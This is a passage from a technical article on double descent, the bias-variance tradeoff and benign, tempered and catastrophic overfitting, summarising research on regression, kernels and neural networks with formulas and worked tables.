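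With a small sample, adding data can therefore move a fixed network towards its peak in test error, as it did in the regression with 40 features. The size of this effect depends on how far n is from the EMC. A network with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of 30 units has 91 weights. If it can fit about as many examples as it has weights, going from 70 examples to 90 would bring it to its peak. The network with 4,353 weights from the first section is probably so far past its threshold that even another 200 examples would leave it there.

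A modeller who collects more data should therefore choose the network's size and regularisation again instead of keeping the old settings. More data may hurt when the training procedure can only just fit the training set. Nakkiran and colleagues found no case in which more data hurt if training stopped at the best moment, although they knew of no reason it could not happen.

### Does variance rise with width?

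The third premise of the classical argument was that variance rises as a model grows. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* tested this on both small and large samples. In one experiment, Neal and co-authors trained single-hidden-layer networks on 100 MNIST images for 10,000 epochs, without weight decay or dropout. They drew 50 new training sets by sampling with replacement from the original images, trained a network of each width on every set, and measured how much the predictions differed. Both bias and variance fell as width increased.

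The 50 training sets overlap heavily, and each contains only about 63 distinct images because its 100 images were sampled with replacement. The spread between them is therefore an imperfect substitute for the spread between fresh samples. The result also depended on the learning rate. Neal and co-authors tuned it separately for each width on validation data, and when they used 0.01 for every width, bias no longer fell steadily.

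They also separated two sources of variance. A prediction h depends on the training sample S and on the seed O, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The total variance is then

Var(h) = E_S[ Var_O(h | S) ] + Var_S( E_O[h | S] ).

To estimate the variance due to seeds, one trains many networks on the same data with different seeds, measures how much their predictions differ, and averages the result over datasets. To estimate the variance due to sampling, one averages the predictions over seeds and measures how much this average changes between datasets. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the seed variance fell with width once the networks were past the threshold, while the sampling variance rose slowly and then levelled off. Geman and colleagues were thus partly right about the sampling variance, but the seed variance fell by more than it rose.

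Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, found that squared bias fell steadily with network width, while variance rose and then fell. They split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into random halves, trained a ResNet34 on each half, and estimated variance from the disagreement between the two networks. They repeated this for three splits and for widths from 2 to 64. The pattern also held for other architectures, MNIST and several other image datasets. They point out that variance also rises before it falls in the earlier measurements by Neal and co-authors, who did not remark on the rise.

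Expected error is the sum of bias, variance and noise, so a hump in the variance can produce three shapes of test-error curve. If bias is much larger than variance, error falls steadily with width, which was the most common result in Yang and colleagues' experiments. If variance dominates, error rises and then falls, as it did with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Double descent appears when bias dominates at small widths and variance dominates around the hump. Yang and colleagues produced it by adding label noise, which increased the variance. This explains why some experimenters see a peak and others, with cleaner data, see none.

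Variance can have a hump even with unlimited data and no noise, as their simplest theoretical model shows. Suppose the output is a linear function of d inputs. The network has p hidden units that compute fixed random combinations of those inputs, and training fits only the output weights. With unlimited data, the network recovers exactly the part of the true coefficient vector that lies in the p-dimensional subspace its units can see, and loses the rest. The arithmetic is the same as for the lost signal in minimum-norm regression, with p/d in place of n/p. Squared bias is (1 − p/d)², and the remainder of the loss is variance, (p/d)(1 − p/d), which is largest at p = d/2. With a signal strength of 1 this gives:

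| Hidden units per input (p/d) | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the variance here comes from the random hidden units, which the seed determines. A narrow network captures so little of the signal that its predictions hardly vary, and a network with p = d captures all of it whatever the seed. The total error has no peak because bias falls faster than variance rises.

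Umar and colleagues found a similar pattern inside trained networks. They compared the hidden layers of pairs of networks that differed only in their starting weights, checking whether images that were close together in one network were also close together in the other. Agreement was lowest near the peak in test error and almost perfect in very wide networks.

### What sets the height and place of the peak

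Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, extended the regression explanation to trained networks. They calculated how far the fitted weights move when one example is added to the training set. The weights move far in any direction where the training loss has little curvature, because the existing examples hardly constrain them there. For single-output networks trained to a minimum, this gives a lower bound on test loss that is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero curvature. With squared loss and an exact fit, the curvatures are proportional to the squared singular values of a table of how strongly each weight affects the output for each example. This table corresponds to X in regression, and the bound goes to infinity at the threshold. The bound relies on a first-order approximation. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep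 Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, conclude in their review that there is still no complete theory for nonlinear deep networks.

The height of the peak depends mostly on noise and regularisation. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) reports an experiment with 512 examples, 20 per cent label noise and a layer of fixed random ReLU units. Without a penalty, excess risk was 0.034 with 64 units, 0.33 with 528 units and 0.099 with 4,096 units, so the second descent did not bring the risk back down to its level at 64 units. A small ridge penalty removed the peak. More data may not lower the peak. *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) proves, for multilayer networks with a penalty on the weights along each path from input to output, that the peak's height does not shrink as the sample grows, although the low points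 on both sides of it do.

The peak's location is harder to predict from the number of weights. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), a network trained on about 10,000 MNIST images reached 100 per cent training accuracy with 27,562 weights, whereas the n times K rule would require 100,000. The rule is for zero squared error, which requires every output to be exact, while perfect accuracy only requires the correct class to have the largest output. Test accuracy on MNIST kept rising past that point, from 95.4 to 96.9 per cent, with no peak in test error. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 did have a peak near its threshold.

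Regularisation moves the peak as well as lowering it. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap round, like hours on a clock) with some wrong answers in the training set. Stronger weight decay moved the threshold to larger networks and so delayed the second descent. Adding weight decay to a network just past its threshold might therefore push it back towards the peak, even if the peak is also lower. *High-dimensional ridge regression with random features for non-identically distributed data* (2025) finds that the peak's location in random-feature models also depends on how nonlinear the units are.

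The double descent peak can fall furthest from its predicted location on very small problems. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) describes a physical learning device that peaked at a ratio between model size and data of about 5.3, compared with a theoretical prediction of 0.5. Simulated networks with seven or eight trainable parameters behaved similarly. The experimenters attribute much of the discrepancy to the task having only two inputs, since larger networks on tasks with many inputs peaked where theory predicted.

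Many people who train networks on small samples never see the peak because even their smallest networks are past it. In *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026), ten or fewer hidden units were enough to fit every MNIST subset tested, and test error fell as width increased toward 10,000. The peak is also rare in very large models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and image Transformers improve with size, and suggests early stopping may be one reason.

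### What the hypothesis leaves vague

Nakkiran and colleagues call their hypothesis informal, and they have no principled way to choose the tolerance ε. They used 0.1 as a rule of thumb, which causes trouble when labels are noisy. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, a network that learns the true pattern perfectly but fits none of the wrong labels has a training error of 5 per cent. By the definition it has fitted the sample, although it has not begun to fit the noise that produces the peak. With 15 per cent label noise, the same behaviour would give a training error of 15 per cent and would not count as fitting.

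They also don't define "sufficiently smaller" or "sufficiently larger", and say that the width of the critical regime depends on the data and the training procedure in ways they do not fully understand. The regression example by Belkin, Hsu and Xu shows how wide it can be. When features were added in order of importance, error began to rise once their number passed about a third of n, so "sufficiently smaller" would have to mean less than that. Unless somebody fixes the width in advance, a modeller can explain any unexpected rise in error by saying the network must have been inside the critical regime.

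The hypothesis is also limited to procedures based on neural networks and to "natural" data, which it does not define. The restriction matters because linear regression can break the rule for the overparameterised regime. In one case that Hastie and colleagues solved, error rose again as the model grew, even though all the larger models were far past their threshold.

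## Does double descent contradict classical statistics?

Whether double descent contradicts classical statistics depends on the classical claim in question. A standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman warns that a model that fits its training data perfectly is overfitted and will usually predict poorly. Minimum-norm regression and very wide networks can fit perfectly and still predict well. No experiment can contradict the decomposition of expected squared error into noise, squared bias and variance, because it is a mathematical identity. The dispute is about whether test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows more complex, and about how to measure complexity.

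### The case for a second regime

Belkin and colleagues argue that the U-shaped curve is correct but incomplete. They measure a model's capacity by its number of parameters, accept the U-shaped curve below the interpolation threshold, and add a second regime above it, where test error falls again.

Their reason is that a larger model can represent more of the functions that fit the data exactly, and some of the additional ones are smoother. They fitted ten data points with random ReLU units, choosing the minimum-norm solution each time. Going from 40 units to 4,000 cut the scaled length of the coefficient vector from about 695 to about 159, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother. For data without noise, they also proved an upper bound on the error of an exact fit. The bound rises with the fit's norm, a measure of its roughness, so it is lowest for the smoothest exact fit. The theorem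 does not cover noisy data, the main subject of the classical account.

Belkin and colleagues argue that statisticians did not plot the second descent earlier because they mostly used small, fixed sets of features, or flexible methods that they almost always regularised. The peak also occupies a narrow range of model sizes, so a coarse comparison can miss it.

### Two ways of adding parameters

Part of the evidence for a second regime came from random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree divides the inputs into regions, called leaves, and predicts the average training output in each. Belkin and colleagues first gave a single tree more and more leaves. Once it was fully grown, they added parameters by averaging more and more fully grown trees. Test error peaked at the switch from growing one tree to averaging several.

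Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar separated the effects of adding leaves and adding trees in *A U-turn on Double Descent*. Adding leaves to a fixed number of trees gave an error curve that was U-shaped or fell and levelled off, while adding trees with a fixed number of leaves only lowered the error. They could move the peak or remove it by switching from adding leaves to adding trees at 50, 100 or 200 leaves. They found the same in gradient boosting, which adds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The original boosting experiment had first added rounds of boosting and then averaged several boosted models.

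Linear regression has no such visible change, since the modeller just keeps adding features. But they prove that past the threshold the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to finding n combinations of the features, using only the inputs, and then fitting n coefficients to them by ordinary least squares. Features beyond the n-th therefore improve the combinations without adding any fitted coefficients. When they varied the number of combinations and the number of extra features separately on 10,000 MNIST images, error was U-shaped in the first and fell with the second. By alternating between increasing one and increasing the other, they could produce several peaks, including some past n, and a second descent in models that never fitted the training data exactly.

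The peak therefore need not occur at p = n. But moving it meant fitting fewer than n combinations, which is a form of regularisation. A modeller who only adds random features to plain least squares will still see the peak at p = n.

### Effective parameters

To replace the raw count, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar use the fact that all three methods are smoothers, meaning that each prediction is a weighted sum of the training outputs:

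prediction at x = s₁(x)y₁ + s₂(x)y₂ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ.

For fixed weights, noise of variance σ² in the outputs gives the prediction a variance of σ² times the sum of the squared weights. In ordinary regression with p coefficients, this variance averages σ²p/n over the training inputs. Multiplying the average sum of squared weights by n therefore gives back p. They apply the same formula to any set of inputs:

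effective parameters = n × average over those inputs of (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

When a prediction averages the k nearest neighbours, every non-zero weight is 1/k, so the formula gives n/k effective parameters. For the hundred points in the first section, copying the nearest value uses 100 effective parameters and averaging the nearest 21 values uses about 5.

A second descent can't appear when error is measured at the training inputs because, as Curth notes, every interpolating model has the same expected error there, 2σ². When a regression past the threshold predicts at a training input, it puts a weight of 1 on that input's own output and 0 on the others, so it has exactly n effective parameters there, however many features it has. A tree can fit the data exactly with fewer, because one leaf may hold several examples with the same output. Classical theory mostly dealt with prediction at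 the training inputs, and Curth thinks this explains the late discovery of double descent at least as well as the scarcity of very large models does.

At fresh inputs the count can fall. With independent Gaussian features it averages np/(n − p − 1) below the threshold and n²/(p − n − 1) above it. The table applies these formulas to the earlier regression with 40 examples and 100 relevant features:

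| Features included | Effective parameters, training inputs | Effective parameters, fresh inputs | Excess risk, random order | Excess risk, most important first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 14 | 22 | 1.36 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 20 | 42 | 1.68 | 0.09 |
| 38 | 38 | 1,520 | 25.70 | 1.90 |
| 42 | 40 | 1,600 | 25.40 | 1.99 |
| 60 | 40 | 84 | 1.53 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

On fresh inputs, the model with all 100 features is about as sensitive to noise as one with 16 features. When Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar plotted test error against this effective number of parameters, the double descent curves for trees, boosting and regression became families of U-shaped curves, one for each number of trees or extra features.

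This supports the classical account less than it may seem to. The effective count is the variance of the predictions due to noise, multiplied by n/σ², so the claim that variance rises with complexity becomes true by definition. The count also leaves out any signal that the model misses. In the table, 14 features give 22 effective parameters whether they are chosen at random or by importance, but the excess risk is 1.36 for the random features and 0.08 for the most important ones. However, the count can be computed without labels for the fresh inputs. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar used it to choose among boosted models that all had zero training error, although they call the evidence anecdotal.

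Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, propose a measure of model complexity that can include bias and applies to any prediction method. It is the number of features ordinary least squares would need to have the same gap between test and training error as the model. Every model with more parameters than examples is therefore matched to a smaller least-squares model. In their example with 100 examples and up to 300 features, the best model was past the threshold but had fairly low complexity by this measure.

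### Does the argument reach neural networks?

*A U-turn on Double Descent* left the question open for deep networks, whose predictions are not obviously weighted sums of the training labels. The same three researchers returned to it a year later in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024). They wrote the final prediction as the untrained network's prediction plus the change made at each training step, and approximated each change as linear in that step's change to the weights. With squared loss, each weight change is proportional to the gaps between the labels and the current predictions. Adding up the steps therefore gives a weighted sum of the labels, plus a part that depends on the starting weights.

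They then trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 and reproduced double descent as width increased. The effective count on the training images rose throughout, but the count on the test images fell once the networks passed the threshold.

This is good evidence that very wide networks can behave more simply on new inputs than networks at the peak. It covers shallow networks trained with squared loss and a small learning rate, since large steps make the approximation inaccurate. The method also needs the gradient for every training and test example at every step, which probably takes too much computation for very large networks. Nobody has split a network's width into two ways of adding parameters, as the researchers did for trees, so that half of the argument remains a conjecture for deep learning.

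### A well-chosen penalty removes the peak

A different defence of classical statistics is that nobody should have expected good results from unregularised models at the threshold. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved a strong version of this for ridge regression. They assumed a linear relation with d features, independent standard Gaussian inputs and Gaussian noise of constant variance σ². Writing r² for the signal strength as before, the best ridge penalty is

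λ = dσ²/r²,

whatever the number of examples. With this penalty, the excess risk is the expected value of a sum over d directions, in which each direction contributes

σ²/(γ² + λ),

where γ is the singular value of the input table in that direction. Without the penalty, a small γ makes this term explode, which is how the peak arises. With it, the term cannot exceed σ²/λ = r²/d even when γ is zero. All d terms together cannot exceed r², the excess risk of always predicting zero. Adding a training example never lowers a singular value, so each term can only shrink or stay the same, and more data never hurt.

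For the earlier regression with 40 features, noise variance 1 and signal strength 4, the best penalty is 10. The values with the penalty come from the large-sample formula, which is a close approximation at this size:

| Training examples | Excess risk, no penalty | Excess risk, best penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3.05 | 2.56 |
| 30 | 4.33 | 2.00 |
| 38 | 38.2 | 1.64 |
| 60 | 2.11 | 1.00 |

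Nakkiran and colleagues proved a matching result for model size. If the modeller fits a model to d random combinations of the inputs and tunes the penalty for each d, increasing d never raises the expected test error. The tuned penalty removes both the peak and the rising side of the U, so this result doesn't support the classical advice to keep the model small.

Even with the best penalty, more data can raise test error for some data distributions, though the known increases are small. In one counterexample with two features, 98 per cent of examples have only the first feature and an output of exactly 1. The others have only the second, and their output is randomly 20 or −20. No single penalty suits both features, and expected test error rises from below 8.157 with one example to above 8.179 with two. For Gaussian inputs that are correlated or have unequal variances, Nakkiran and colleagues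 only conjectured that more data never raises test error under the best penalty. *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* (2023) has since proved, in the large-sample limit, that error with the best penalty never falls as the ratio of features to examples rises. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) shows that a badly tuned penalty can leave the error curve uneven.

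*A Ridge Too Far* (2025) reviews work showing that the best ridge penalty can be zero or negative, depending on the geometry of the data. A negative penalty undoes some of the shrinkage that the minimum-norm solution already applies.

For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of weight decay. Networks with little or no weight decay showed double descent. When they picked the best weight decay for each width, test error fell almost steadily as the networks grew. No single value was best at every width, so a network that uses a value chosen for another size may still show a peak in test error. Finding the right value takes held-out data, which are scarce in a small dataset.

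### A soft preference for simple fits

Andrew Gordon Wilson goes further in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, arguing that double descent never required a new theory. In his view, the classical mistake was to prevent overfitting by ruling functions out, when a modeller can allow every function and merely prefer the simpler ones. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias. For example, a modeller can fit a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x, so that the fit uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. In Wilson's tests on three target curves, this polynomial matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial at every sample size.

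According to Wilson, growing a network past its threshold creates such a preference without any explicit penalty. Many settings of the weights then fit the data perfectly, so they all have the same training loss. As the network grows, flat solutions, in which the weights can move without much increase in loss, make up a larger share of these settings, and training is more likely to find one. Flat solutions tend to be simpler, but the link is imperfect, because rescaling the weights can change the flatness without changing the predictions.

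Wilson measures this with effective dimensionality. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the curvatures of the loss in different directions, and α is a positive constant, it is

λ₁/(λ₁ + α) + λ₂/(λ₂ + α) + …

Each strongly curved direction adds nearly 1 and each flat one nearly 0, so the sum is roughly the number of weights that the data determine. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100 and in a linear model, this sum rose up to the threshold and then fell along with test error.

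Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar object that a measure of this kind cannot explain the linear case, because it does not fall once p exceeds n. They are right for independent features. Only n curvatures are non-zero past the threshold, and each grows roughly in proportion to p, so each term approaches 1 and the sum approaches n. Wilson's linear example is a special case in which every feature equals the output plus noise. Effective dimensionality may describe trained networks well, but it is not a general explanation of double descent.

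Wilson also argues that older theory already guarantees good predictions from large models that have simple fits. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where K is the number of bits needed to describe the fitted function in a code chosen before seeing the data. The number of weights does not appear. Bounds of this type limit the error of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10 to 16.6 per cent, which VC dimension could never do. With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, however, a margin of 0.2 requires K to be about 7 bits, enough to single out one of about 150 functions. For small datasets the theory explains why a large model can predict well, but it cannot certify that a particular one does.

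### Why the peak seldom appears in practice

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that double descent is an edge case, a surprising result that poses no real problem for people who build models, because large models in everyday use rarely show the peak. It appears when researchers plot error against the number of parameters and leave out the regularisation that practitioners routinely use, including early stopping and the effects of stochastic gradient descent. They therefore see little value in explaining the curve for its own sake, but think it is useful for testing broader theories. They list the effective-parameter measure and new work on memorisation and the bias-variance tradeoff among its benefits.

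Their argument is convincing for language models and large image models. It is weaker for someone training a network of about a hundred weights on a hundred examples, because the network may well be near the threshold and there are few held-out examples for tuning a penalty.

### Common ground

All sides accept that expected squared error can be decomposed into bias, variance and noise, and none claims that the number of parameters alone predicts test error. Belkin and colleagues plot error against the number of parameters, but they attribute the second descent to the smoothness of the chosen fit, which that number doesn't measure. The causes of the error curve also can't be read from its shape. Neal points out that test error can fall while variance is still rising, so testing the classical account requires measuring bias and variance separately.

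The proposed replacements for parameter counting cannot be determined from a network's architecture before training. Effective parameters and effective dimensionality can be measured only on a trained model, and the best penalty depends on the noise level and signal strength, which the modeller rarely knows. Choosing a network therefore still means training several and comparing their errors on held-out data.

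## When fitting the noise is harmless, costly or ruinous

A network past its interpolation threshold can reproduce every noisy training value exactly. That does no harm in itself, because nobody needs predictions for the training examples. The harm depends on how much that noise affects predictions on new inputs. According to *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, all models that interpolate large noisy samples store the same amount of noise, and the harmless and costly ones differ only in their predictions on new inputs.

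### Three kinds of overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning procedures by their expected test error as the sample grows. A learning procedure here specifies which model to fit at every sample size n, so it can include using a wider network when there are more data. Rₙ is the procedure's expected test error with n examples, and R* is the error of the best possible predictor, which under squared error is the noise variance σ².

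| Kind of overfitting | Squared error | Error rate with K equally common classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | Rₙ tends to R* | Rₙ tends to R* |
| Tempered | Rₙ tends to a finite value above R* | Rₙ tends to a value between R* and 1 − 1/K |
| Catastrophic | Rₙ tends to infinity | Rₙ tends to 1 − 1/K, the error of random guessing |

Every procedure whose error has a limit falls into one of these classes. With a single input variable, connecting neighbouring data points with straight lines is tempered, and fitting one polynomial of ever higher order through all of them is catastrophic.

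The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the output of the closest training example, is the simplest tempered method. In a large sample the closest example is very near the new input, so the prediction is roughly f(x) plus that example's noise, and the excess risk tends to σ². It goes no higher because the rule copies the noise without amplifying it, unlike regression at the interpolation threshold.

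Averaging a fixed number k of neighbours lowers the limit to σ²/k, which is still tempered. If k grows slowly with the sample size, for example in proportion to ln n, the rule becomes benign but no longer interpolates. In two-class classification, if a share p of the labels is wrong, copying the nearest neighbour's label gives the wrong class in a share p of cases, however many examples there are.

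### Bartlett's condition

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm solution in linear regression is benign. The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the data along a set of perpendicular directions, from the strongest to the weakest. Ignore the first k directions and define two "effective ranks" for the rest:

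rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

Both ranks measure how many directions share the remaining variance. They equal N if N directions remain with equal variance, and are close to 1 if one direction has nearly all of the variance.

Now let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn, where b is a constant above 1. The first k* directions are the strong ones, and the others form a long, fairly even tail. When k* is small compared with n, the excess risk that comes from noise is, up to a constant factor,

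σ² (k*/n + n/R), with R evaluated at k*.

The first term is the variance of a regression with k* coefficients. The second is the noise that reaches the predictions through the weak directions, and it is small when those directions greatly outnumber the examples. The fit must also preserve the signal, which requires r₀, the total variance of the inputs divided by λ₁, to be small compared with n. Overfitting is benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R all go to zero as the sample grows. If k* is more than a fixed fraction of n, the excess risk stays above a fixed multiple of σ².

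The condition holds, for example, when the inputs have five strong directions with variance 1, which carry all the signal, and n² weak directions with variance n^(−3/2) each.

| Quantity | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak directions | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Total variance of the weak directions | 10 | 100 |
| r₀/n | 0.15 | 0.0105 |
| k*/n | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| n/R | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

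In the column for 100 examples, the weak part of each training example has a squared length of about 10, and the weak parts of any two examples are almost perpendicular. The model can fit the noise in one example by adding a little of that example's weak part to its coefficients, which hardly changes its predictions for the others or for a new input. The minimum-norm solution therefore behaves like ridge regression on the five strong directions with a penalty of 10, and the weak directions fit whatever that regression leaves over. Mei and Montanari found the same kind of built-in penalty in very wide random-feature networks.

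The large-sample formula that Mallinar and colleagues use for such problems gives an excess risk from noise of about 0.05σ², the same as ordinary least squares on the five strong directions alone. The model also loses about 1 per cent of the signal, so with signal strength 4 and noise variance 1, the total excess risk is 0.09. If all 10,005 directions had the same variance, as in the Gaussian examples of the second section, the excess risk would be 3.97, barely better than always predicting zero.

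The condition fails if λᵢ = 1/i². The variances beyond the k-th then add up to about 1/k, and the next one is about 1/k², so rₖ is about k. It reaches bn only when k is about bn, which is more than the number of examples, so the variances can't be split into a few strong directions and a long, even tail. Mallinar and colleagues calculate that when the variances fall as 1/i^α, with α above 1, test error tends to ασ². For α = 2, the excess risk therefore tends to σ², as it does for the nearest-neighbour rule.

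If the list of variances is infinite and stays the same as n grows, benign overfitting is possible only under narrow conditions. For variances of the form 1/(i^α (ln(i + 1))^β), Bartlett and colleagues show that it happens only if α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. Even then, the noise terms can shrink slowly. With β = 2, both shrink like 1/ln n, so going from 100 examples to a million only cuts them to a third. Benign overfitting is much easier when the number of directions grows faster than the sample, as in the worked example. It then happens with any quickly falling list of variances if the inputs also contain a little independent noise in far more than n directions. The total variance of that noise has to be small compared with n, or the built-in penalty shrinks the signal to almost nothing, but it must not be exponentially small in n.

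The theorem assumes that the features are linear mixtures of independent variables, but the features of a very wide network are not. Bartlett and colleagues say that their result doesn't apply directly to such networks, though they think slowly falling variances may matter there too.

### Why a few inputs make it harder

Small scientific and economic datasets often have five to thirty inputs. A network can build thousands of features from them, but these are all functions of the same few numbers, and their variances usually fall too quickly to leave a long tail of similar values.

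Kernel regression is the standard model for studying this. It predicts using a weighted sum of the similarities between a new input and each training input, with the weights set to fit the training data. It amounts to minimum-norm regression on a very large set of features, and very wide networks trained in small steps behave almost like it. The Laplace kernel measures similarity as e^(−distance/w), where w is a chosen width. With d input variables, the variance of its i-th feature falls as 1/i^((d+1)/d), so the formula of Mallinar and colleagues gives an excess risk that tends to σ²/d, where σ² is the noise variance. The variances fall at the same rate for wide ReLU networks in the kernel regime. With ten input variables, overfitting would thus add a tenth of the noise variance to the risk in the limit.

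That figure assumes the features are independent Gaussian variables, which is only approximately true. With one input, interpolation with the Laplace kernel approaches straight lines between neighbouring points. A prediction a fraction t of the way between two points has noise variance σ²((1 − t)² + t²), which averages 2σ²/3 over the gap, while the formula gives σ². The overfitting is tempered under either value. With the Gaussian kernel, whose similarity depends on squared distance, the feature variances fall faster than any power of i and interpolation is catastrophic. In the experiments, though, its error began to climb at a larger sample size when there were more inputs.

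Rakhlin and Zhai proved in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (2018) that Laplace interpolation is not benign in any fixed input dimension. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues extended this in *Mind the spikes* (2023) to models that overfit without interpolating. If a model's training error is at least a fixed fraction below the noise variance σ², and the fitted function is not much rougher than the minimum-norm interpolant, then the model's excess risk stays above a fixed multiple of σ². Their theorems cover several common kernels and the kernels of ReLU networks.

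A function with moderate slopes that passes through one of n noisy values is also wrong near that point, over roughly 1/n of the input space. A model that fits a fixed share of these values is therefore wrong over a fixed share of the space, whatever n is.

A rougher function can fit the noise harmlessly. Haas and colleagues add a very narrow spike to an ordinary kernel, so the fitted function follows a sensible ridge regression almost everywhere and jumps to the noisy value only right next to each training point. For neural networks, they get the same effect by adding a small, high-frequency wave to the ReLU function, with an amplitude of about 0.014 and a full cycle every 0.06 units.

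They tested this on 15 points from a circle, with noise variance 0.25 and a network of 20,000 hidden units. The ordinary ReLU network interpolated the points too smoothly and predicted badly. The network with the added wave also interpolated them, but its test error was close to the best possible. This shows that interpolation can be harmless with two inputs. The method has little practical use for real datasets, because a well-chosen ridge penalty gives the same smooth curve without the spikes, and the researchers do not know how to design such units for more complex networks.

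### Spikes in ReLU networks with one input

The kernel results do not cover networks that learn their features. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) analyses a network with one input and one hidden layer of unlimited width, using the smallest weights that fit every training point exactly. The resulting curve is made of straight pieces, but they do not always run directly from one data point to the next. Where joining the points with straight lines would make the curve bend the same way at two neighbouring points, the network instead extends the lines on either side of the pair until they meet. This replaces two bends with one and creates a spike between the points.

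For the same fitted curve, overfitting is provably tempered when measured by absolute error and catastrophic when measured by squared error. Roughly, this is because a tall spike needs steep pieces on both sides, and so two pairs of unusually close points with different outputs. When the inputs are random, the chance that a given pair is at least t times closer than usual is about 1/t, and the chance for two pairs is about 1/t². The average spike height is then finite, but the average squared height is not. The same estimate suggests that squared error grows only about as fast as ln n, where n is the number of training points, so "catastrophic" does not mean that the error is huge at a hundred points.

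If the inputs lie on an even grid, no two points are unusually close, and overfitting is tempered under both measures. The hundred points in the first section, at x = 0.01, 0.02 and so on, are evenly spaced, but incomes or ages collected in a survey would not be.

### From one input to thousands

In classification, the height of a spike hardly matters, because only the sign of the output counts. In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023) studied a simple task in which the true class is always the same and a share p of the training labels is wrong. They prove that with one input variable, a network with one hidden layer at a local optimum predicts the wrong class in a share of cases proportional to p. With n examples and somewhat more than n² input variables, the error goes to zero if p is small.

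Their experiments tested the cases in between, training networks on 500 and on 2,000 examples until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. As the number of inputs grew relative to the number of examples, the error moved gradually from proportional to p to nearly zero, well before the number of inputs reached the n² that the proof requires. When p was close to one half, the error stayed clearly above zero even with the most inputs they tried. Once the networks were wide enough to interpolate, increasing their width from 50 to 3,000 hidden units made almost no difference to how well they absorbed noise.

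Later theory has lowered the number of inputs required for benign overfitting. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) requires the number of inputs to grow only in proportion to n, which still means about as many inputs as examples, or more. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all benign results for neural networks assume far more inputs than examples, and that a fixed number of inputs is often more realistic.

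### What a limit means for a hundred points

*Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) defines benign overfitting as a property of a sequence of learning problems, one for each sample size n, so overfitting on a single dataset can't be classed as benign or tempered. For example, a table of 100 patients and 50 measurements could begin a sequence in which researchers add patients but keep the same 50 measurements, or one in which they add measurements much faster than patients. Interpolation might be tempered in the first sequence and benign in the second, even though a model that interpolates this table has the same error in both.

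The bounds of Bartlett and colleagues hold for any sample size, but they contain unknown constants, so we cannot use them to tell whether the excess risk at n = 100 is 0.05σ² or σ². *Deep lifts* (2026) proves an error bound, also valid at a fixed sample size, for networks trained on partly corrupted labels. The bound levels off at a value proportional to the share of corrupted labels.

For someone with 100 examples, the theory is most useful as a guide to what determines the error added by fitting the noise. That error is some multiple of the noise variance, so it is small when the outputs are nearly exact. The multiple tends to be small when the input variables far outnumber the examples and large when there are only a few input variables. The theoretical limits leave out the error in learning the signal, which may well be the larger part of the total error with 100 examples.

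### A hundred digits and two hundred patients

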